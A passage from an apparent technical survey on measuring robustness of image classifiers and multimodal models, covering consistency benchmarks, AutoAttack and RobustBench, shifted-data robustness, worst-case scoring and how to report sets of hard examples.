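Lee's SigLIP results are hard to believe. Pham and colleagues tested a SigLIP model of the same base size on SugarCrepe, and it ranked the true caption above one with a replaced object 95.3% of the time. Lee's figure for object changes is about 47%, although both tests use captions from the MS COCO photograph collection. Lee attributes the results to SigLIP's training loss, which judges each image-caption pair separately instead of ranking captions against each other. But a difference this large suggests a problem in how one of the tests was run, more likely Lee's, since a working model has no obvious reason to score below chance.

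Neither measure counts hard positives directly. A paraphrase's score can drop by 0.02 and stay well above the scores of all the false captions, or drop by 0.005 and fall below one of them. The three-caption test distinguishes these two cases.

### Consistency on questions that people find easy

Newer models answer questions about text and pictures in words, so a test can check their answers directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They form 136 families of one original and three close variants. For each question, at least one model from a small panel had missed it in four tries. Four people attempted each original, and the researchers kept it only if at least three answered correctly.

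They gave each question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. The stricter score is the probability that four tries on each of the four questions in a family, 16 answers in all, are all correct. If a model gets c of its six tries right on a question, the probability for that question is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from n. The score for the family multiplies the four results. On this score the five best models averaged 86%, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

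The consistency score is closer to a count of hard positives because it compares a question with the others in its family. Suppose a model always solves three questions in a family and always misses the fourth, which people find just as easy. The fourth is a hard positive, and the family scores zero. The single-try score is 75%, which a model that is unreliable on all four questions could also get. Most failures of the better models fit this pattern of one missed question. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one question with a failed try. Different models also tended to miss the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

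Some of the shortfall has another cause. On average, about half of it came from questions a model missed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Any score that requires 16 correct answers will also be lower than one that requires only one. The variants keep the type of task but not always the answer, so they are not paraphrases in Lee's sense.

People haven't taken the strict version of the test. On the original questions that stayed in the set, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the five best models on a single try. A person with that accuracy whose mistakes were independent would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, so the 86% isn't evidence that the models are less consistent than a person. Nor is it an estimate of reliability in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that some models had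 missed. The questions are still easy in the sense that matters for a hard positive, because most people agree on the answers.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning before answering reduced visual errors much less than errors on text. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

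In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a puzzle after the researchers had changed an important detail. These mistakes resemble those of the robust digit classifiers.

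## What a robustness evaluation should measure

Researchers use "robustness" for at least four measurements, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another. The measurements differ in which images they use and whether they involve searching for the most harmful change to an image.

| Measurement | Test pictures | Changes to them | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a bounded attack | Same source as the training pictures | Worst noise found within ε | Can an attacker change the answer with faint noise? |
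| Accuracy on shifted data | New places, angles or weather | None by an attacker | How often is the classifier right in these conditions? |
| Adversarial accuracy on shifted data | New places, angles or weather | Worst noise found within ε | Does resistance to noise hold up in these conditions? |
| Resistance to natural search | Usually the same source as the training pictures | Worst pose, background or weather found | Can a search find an ordinary-looking change that causes a mistake? |

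The owner of a camera that counts deer faces no attackers and needs to know its accuracy on shifted data, preferably on pictures from the forest where the camera will hang. A website that blocks banned images has attackers, so its operator needs to know the accuracy under a bounded attack. If users upload pictures unlike the training data, the operator also needs the adversarial accuracy on shifted data. Attackers can also crop, rotate or recolour a picture, and testing for this requires a search over such changes. The same kind of search can help the camera's developer find weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often they will cause errors in use.

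### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard test for faint noise is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a row. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs, so it can work even when the gradients are useless. AutoAttack runs each attack only on the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones, and it counts a picture as correct only if all four attacks fail.

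The two PGD versions maximize different losses, because cross-entropy sometimes gives an attacker nothing to follow. Suppose a classifier gives a goldfish picture the scores 6 for "goldfish", 3 for "mud turtle" and 1 for "starfish". Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the answer unchanged, but the probability of "goldfish" is then so close to 1 that a computer may round the gradient to zero. The second loss avoids this by using a ratio:

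(highest wrong score − correct score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This is (3 − 6)/(6 − 1) = −0.6 both before and after the multiplication.

RobustBench publicly ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues, who run it, exclude classifiers that tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. These include classifiers that have mostly zero gradients, make random choices, or solve an optimization problem for each image.

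The ranking doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy a robust classifier loses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 of the ranked networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table gives the top scores from Croce and colleagues and the average drop in ordinary accuracy from *VanillaBench*. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and bound | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | Average loss of clean accuracy, all robust networks |
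|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 8.5 points |

The first score is from the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million samples. The newest networks in RobustBench date from 2024, and the ranking leaves out at least one stronger result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack and 83.9% on clean images. They trained a network of about a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned web images.

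Small differences near the top of the RobustBench ranking mean little. The two leading ImageNet networks are 0.12 percentage points apart, which is six images in a test set of 5,000. The robust ConvNeXt-L scores 58.48% on RobustBench but 60.1% in the results Reznik and colleagues list, which use 1,000 images.

A better attack can also change how networks rank. Bunzel lists the network MeanSparse at 75.28% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and a version of it at 62.12% on ImageNet, which would put it first on both. Croce and colleagues list 73.10% and 58.92%, which put it second and third. The figures probably differ because Bunzel used the AutoAttack scores, while RobustBench ranks each network by the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached.

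### Noise attacks on shifted pictures

RobustBench attacks only pictures from the same source as the training data. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust classifiers more broadly. It attacked pictures from 23 dataset shifts with the same kind of noise that each classifier had trained on. The shifts include new photographs, such as those in ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and the 15 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C. It also ran six attacks that the classifiers had not trained on, using pictures from the original test sets. For classifiers trained on l-infinity noise, the six attacks listed on the OODRobustBench website are two perceptual attacks, recolouring, bending, stronger l-infinity noise and l2 noise.

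| Training | Loss on shifted pictures | Loss under unseen attacks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity noise | 18 points | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 noise | 20 points | 42 points | 31 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity noise | 27 points | 22 points | 24 points |

Li and colleagues observe that the most robust classifiers have the largest drops in robust accuracy, measured in percentage points. Averaged over both kinds of test, the top CIFAR-10 network in their table falls from 70.8% to 40.1%, while the bottom one falls from 43.3% to 25.1%. But each loses a little over 40% of its original score, and the top network is still far ahead.

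Much of the loss on shifted pictures comes from natural failures. A picture that a classifier gets wrong without noise also counts as a failure under attack, so we can split the results for the top network into three parts:

| Pictures | Wrong without noise | Wrong only with noise | Right under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test pictures | 6.8% | 22.5% | 70.8% |
| Shifted pictures | 24.0% | 31.6% | 44.5% |

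Robust accuracy falls by 26.3 points, and 17.2 of those points come from images that the network gets wrong even without noise. Better protection against noise wouldn't recover those 17.2 points.

Classifiers with higher robust accuracy on the original pictures usually also had higher robust accuracy on shifted ones. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on l-infinity noise, the average over four sets of new pictures closely follows a straight line:

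robust accuracy on new pictures = 0.64 × robust accuracy on original pictures − 6.3

The line accounts for 99% of the variation between networks. It predicts 25.7% for a network that scores 50% on the original pictures, and 38.5% for one that scores 70%.

The line only compares robust classifiers with each other, and both of its scores include an attack, so it does not conflict with the finding that robust training leaves natural failures in place. Li and colleagues also tested whether robust accuracy on the original pictures predicts accuracy on shifted pictures without noise, and found no evident link on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet. A high RobustBench ranking is therefore of little use to the owner of the deer camera.

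The straight line also fits some shifts much better than others. It fits less well for ImageNet-A, fog, contrast and noise, and the networks that depart from it are mostly high-performing ones. On ImageNet, an extra 10 points of robust accuracy on the original images brought only about 1 extra point on foggy images.

If the fitted lines held up to a perfect score on the original pictures, robust accuracy on shifted pictures would reach only 66% for CIFAR-10 networks trained on l-infinity noise and 43% for ImageNet. The published version, *OODRobustBench* (2024), reports a check that supports the prediction that existing methods are unlikely to do well under these shifts. The exact ceilings are less certain because they extend the lines far beyond the networks used to fit them, and no network in the CIFAR-10 table scored much above 70%.

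### Effective robustness

A classifier may do better on shifted pictures just because it is better in general. Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to separate the two:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted pictures − accuracy that the trend predicts

The original trend, fitted to ordinary classifiers, predicts a classifier's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the original ones. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to robust accuracy, which is accuracy under attack. Suppose a network's robust accuracy is 70% on the original CIFAR-10 pictures and 42% on the new ones. The trend predicts 38.5% on the new pictures for such a network, so its effective robustness is 42 − 38.5 = 3.5 points.

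Effective robustness is useful for deciding which training methods to study, but not for choosing a classifier. A network that scores 50% on the original pictures and 30% on the new ones has an effective robustness of 4.3 points, but the network with 3.5 points is more accurate on both sets.

Li and colleagues found that extra training data raised effective robustness on shifted pictures and under unseen attacks. Larger networks improved it on shifted pictures but lowered it under unseen attacks. One training method had an effective robustness of 16.2 points under unseen attacks, and a network trained with it ranked 70th on the original test but third overall. Such a large jump needs checking with other attacks, because a high score can also mean that the six attacks used don't work well on that kind of network.

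### Average and worst-case scores

RobustBench measures accuracy under the worst noise found for each picture, but it averages accuracy over different kinds of weather and damage. That average can hide a large drop in accuracy on one kind. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training helps on average across the 15 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 pictures. But in the heaviest fog, three networks trained on l-infinity noise were right on only 22.0% to 38.8% of 1,000 pictures, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network.

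How much this matters depends on how often there is fog. The failure rate in use is

sum over all conditions of (share of pictures in that condition × failure rate in it)

One of the three robust networks misclassifies 10.3% of clean pictures and 68.9% of pictures in the heaviest fog. If 1% of its input pictures have the heaviest fog and the rest are clean, its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 68.9% + 0.99 × 10.3% ≈ 10.9%. The fog adds only 0.6 points, which may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but someone relying on the network in a foggy harbour needs to know the 68.9% rate. Dünkel and colleagues also recommend reporting results at each strength of a change.

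Averages over different attacks can be just as misleading. Laidlaw and colleagues' network trained on l-infinity noise averaged 22.5% accuracy across their five attacks, but it classified only 0.5% of pictures correctly under all five. An attacker who can choose the attack for each picture will succeed on the other 99.5%.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranks classifiers by their average and worst-case performance across attacks. It covers 16 defended networks and nine types of attack, including noise, recolouring and bending, each at 20 strengths. Newer defences had improved the average score, but every network did worse than random guessing against the worst attack.

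### Why search results are not failure rates

When a search finds a failure for most of the pictures it starts from, the classifier may still be right on nearly all natural variants of them. Rozsa and colleagues' digit networks, for example, got about 2.2% of randomly distorted digits wrong. If every variant of a picture failed independently at that rate, the chance of finding at least one failure among n variants would be

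1 − (1 − 0.022)ⁿ

| Variants tried per picture | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 67% |
| 200 | 98.8% |

One researcher could therefore report a failure rate of 2.2% and another an attack success rate of 67% for the same classifier. The attack success rate depends on how many variants the search may try, so it means little unless the report also gives that limit.

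A test with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent random trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is below 5% for any p above about 0.1%, so the test puts the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. That may be good enough for a system in ordinary use, but it gives little assurance against a determined attacker. If the true rate were 0.01%, which is consistent with the same result, an attacker who tried a million random variants would find about 100 failures.

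A classifier's results on variants of one picture are correlated, because the variants share the same object, lighting and background. In the rotation experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 63.4% of ImageNet photographs after one random rotation and shift. If failures were independent across ten such random changes, the network would classify only about 1% of photographs (0.634¹⁰) correctly after all ten, but it managed 47.8%. Some photographs are hard in almost any position and others are easy in nearly all of them, so ten tests on one photograph provide much less information than one test on each of ten photographs.

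Correlated trials also weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. If 3,000 trials consist of 60 variants of each of 50 photographs, and the variants of a photograph always pass or fail together, the test has only 50 independent trials. A result of no failures then shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

Most searches don't sample at random. To find pictures that two robust classifiers label differently, Reznik and colleagues tested 22 candidates per round for up to 500 rounds, and ran eight such searches for every combination of classifiers and classes. These 2,688 searches tested up to 29.6 million candidates and produced 991 of the 1,008 pictures in the study. The four classifiers' near-chance agreement with people on the pictures made to target them therefore doesn't mean that the classifiers get half of ordinary photographs wrong.

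### How many different failures are there?

A long list of failures can have few causes. Suppose a search finds 1,000 failures. In 950 of them, the classifier labels a school bus in snow as a snowplough, and the other 50 each have a different cause and a different wrong label. A developer who adds snowy buses to the training data might cut the failure rate on this set from 100% to 5%, but 50 of the 51 weaknesses would remain. A developer who fixed those 50 but not the buses would still see a failure rate of 95%.

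Near-copies also make a result look more precise than it is. If a classifier fails on about half of 1,000 independent pictures, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the pictures instead come from 50 equal-sized groups of near-copies, and each group passes or fails as a whole, the standard error is about 7 points.

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of different wrong classes. In the bus example this gives 51, which hides the fact that nearly all the failures are the same. A better count uses the share pᵢ of failures that go to each wrong class:

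effective number of classes = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This equals 51 if all 51 classes are equally common, but only about 1.5 for the bus example. Wrong labels are still an unreliable guide to causes. When Alcorn and colleagues rendered 30 objects in random poses, the classifier gave them 990 different labels, although mainly the pose varied.

Researchers can also compare the generated failures with a varied reference set, such as real photographs that fool the classifier. A network turns every picture into a list of features, so that similar pictures lie close together. Two common measures then use the distance from each picture to its kth nearest neighbour in its own set:

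- Recall draws a ball with that radius around each generated picture and counts the share of reference pictures that fall inside any ball.
- Coverage draws the balls around the reference pictures instead and counts the share of balls that contain a generated picture.

A single outlying generated picture can inflate recall. Suppose there is only one feature, the reference pictures lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the generated ones lie at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9. With k = 1, the picture at 9 has its nearest generated neighbour 7.8 away, so its ball extends down to 1.2 and contains four of the five reference pictures. The ball around the picture at 1.0 contains the remaining one, so recall is 100%. Coverage is only 40%, because no generated picture lies within 1 of the reference pictures at 3, 4 and 5.

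Adding a thousand copies of the picture at 1.0 wouldn't raise coverage. But both measures depend on the network that computes the features. If those features barely change with the camera angle, failures at many angles will count as similar.

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) maps inputs by features that people can understand. For handwritten digits, the axes might be brightness and slant. The program divides the map into cells and keeps one input in each, the one that causes a mistake or comes closest to causing one. It then makes small changes to these inputs, which can produce inputs for other cells. Each cell with a failure counts once, so 1,000 failures in one cell count as 1, while 40 failures in 40 different cells count as 40.

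The map shows a developer where the classifier fails, such as on faint digits that slant to the left. It can't distinguish failures by a feature that nobody chose as an axis. The cells at the edges may also contain digits that people can't read, so evaluators need to check the labels in those cells before counting the failures.

Grouping failures by cause is the most useful for repairs, but it takes more work. A tester can remove the snow from the bus picture and run the classifier again. If the answer becomes "school bus", the snow was at least part of the cause. The tester then does the same with the angle, the lighting and any other objects. Some pictures will belong to several groups, because a classifier may fail only when snow and an odd angle occur together.

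Counting each cause of failure once doesn't give a failure rate, because some causes occur more often than others. If the classifier will be used on snowy roads, buses in snow may deserve most of the weight. A report should therefore give the number of separate causes and how often each is likely to occur in use.

### What to report with a set of hard positives

Anyone who publishes a set of hard positives should include six things:

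- The source model is the classifier that guided the search or filtered the photographs. Its score belongs in a separate row, as ResNet-50's does on ImageNet-A.
- The search budget includes the number of starting pictures, the number of variants or queries for each, and how many searches failed. Without the failed searches, nobody can work out a success rate.
- The label check should state how many people saw each picture, which answers they could give and how much agreement the researchers required. It should also cover a sample of the pictures that the classifier got right.
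- Diversity needs at least the number of separate starting pictures and the number of failures in the largest group. A measure such as coverage should come with the name of the network that computed the features.
- The clean baseline is the classifier's accuracy on similar pictures that nobody selected for being hard. For generated pictures, these should come from the same generator without any steering. For a robust classifier, Bunzel recommends also giving the clean accuracy of an ordinary network, ideally one with the same design.
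- Transfer is the failure rate of other classifiers on the same pictures, next to their failure rate on unselected ones. Alcorn and colleagues' chosen poses, for example, fooled AlexNet hardly more often than random poses did.
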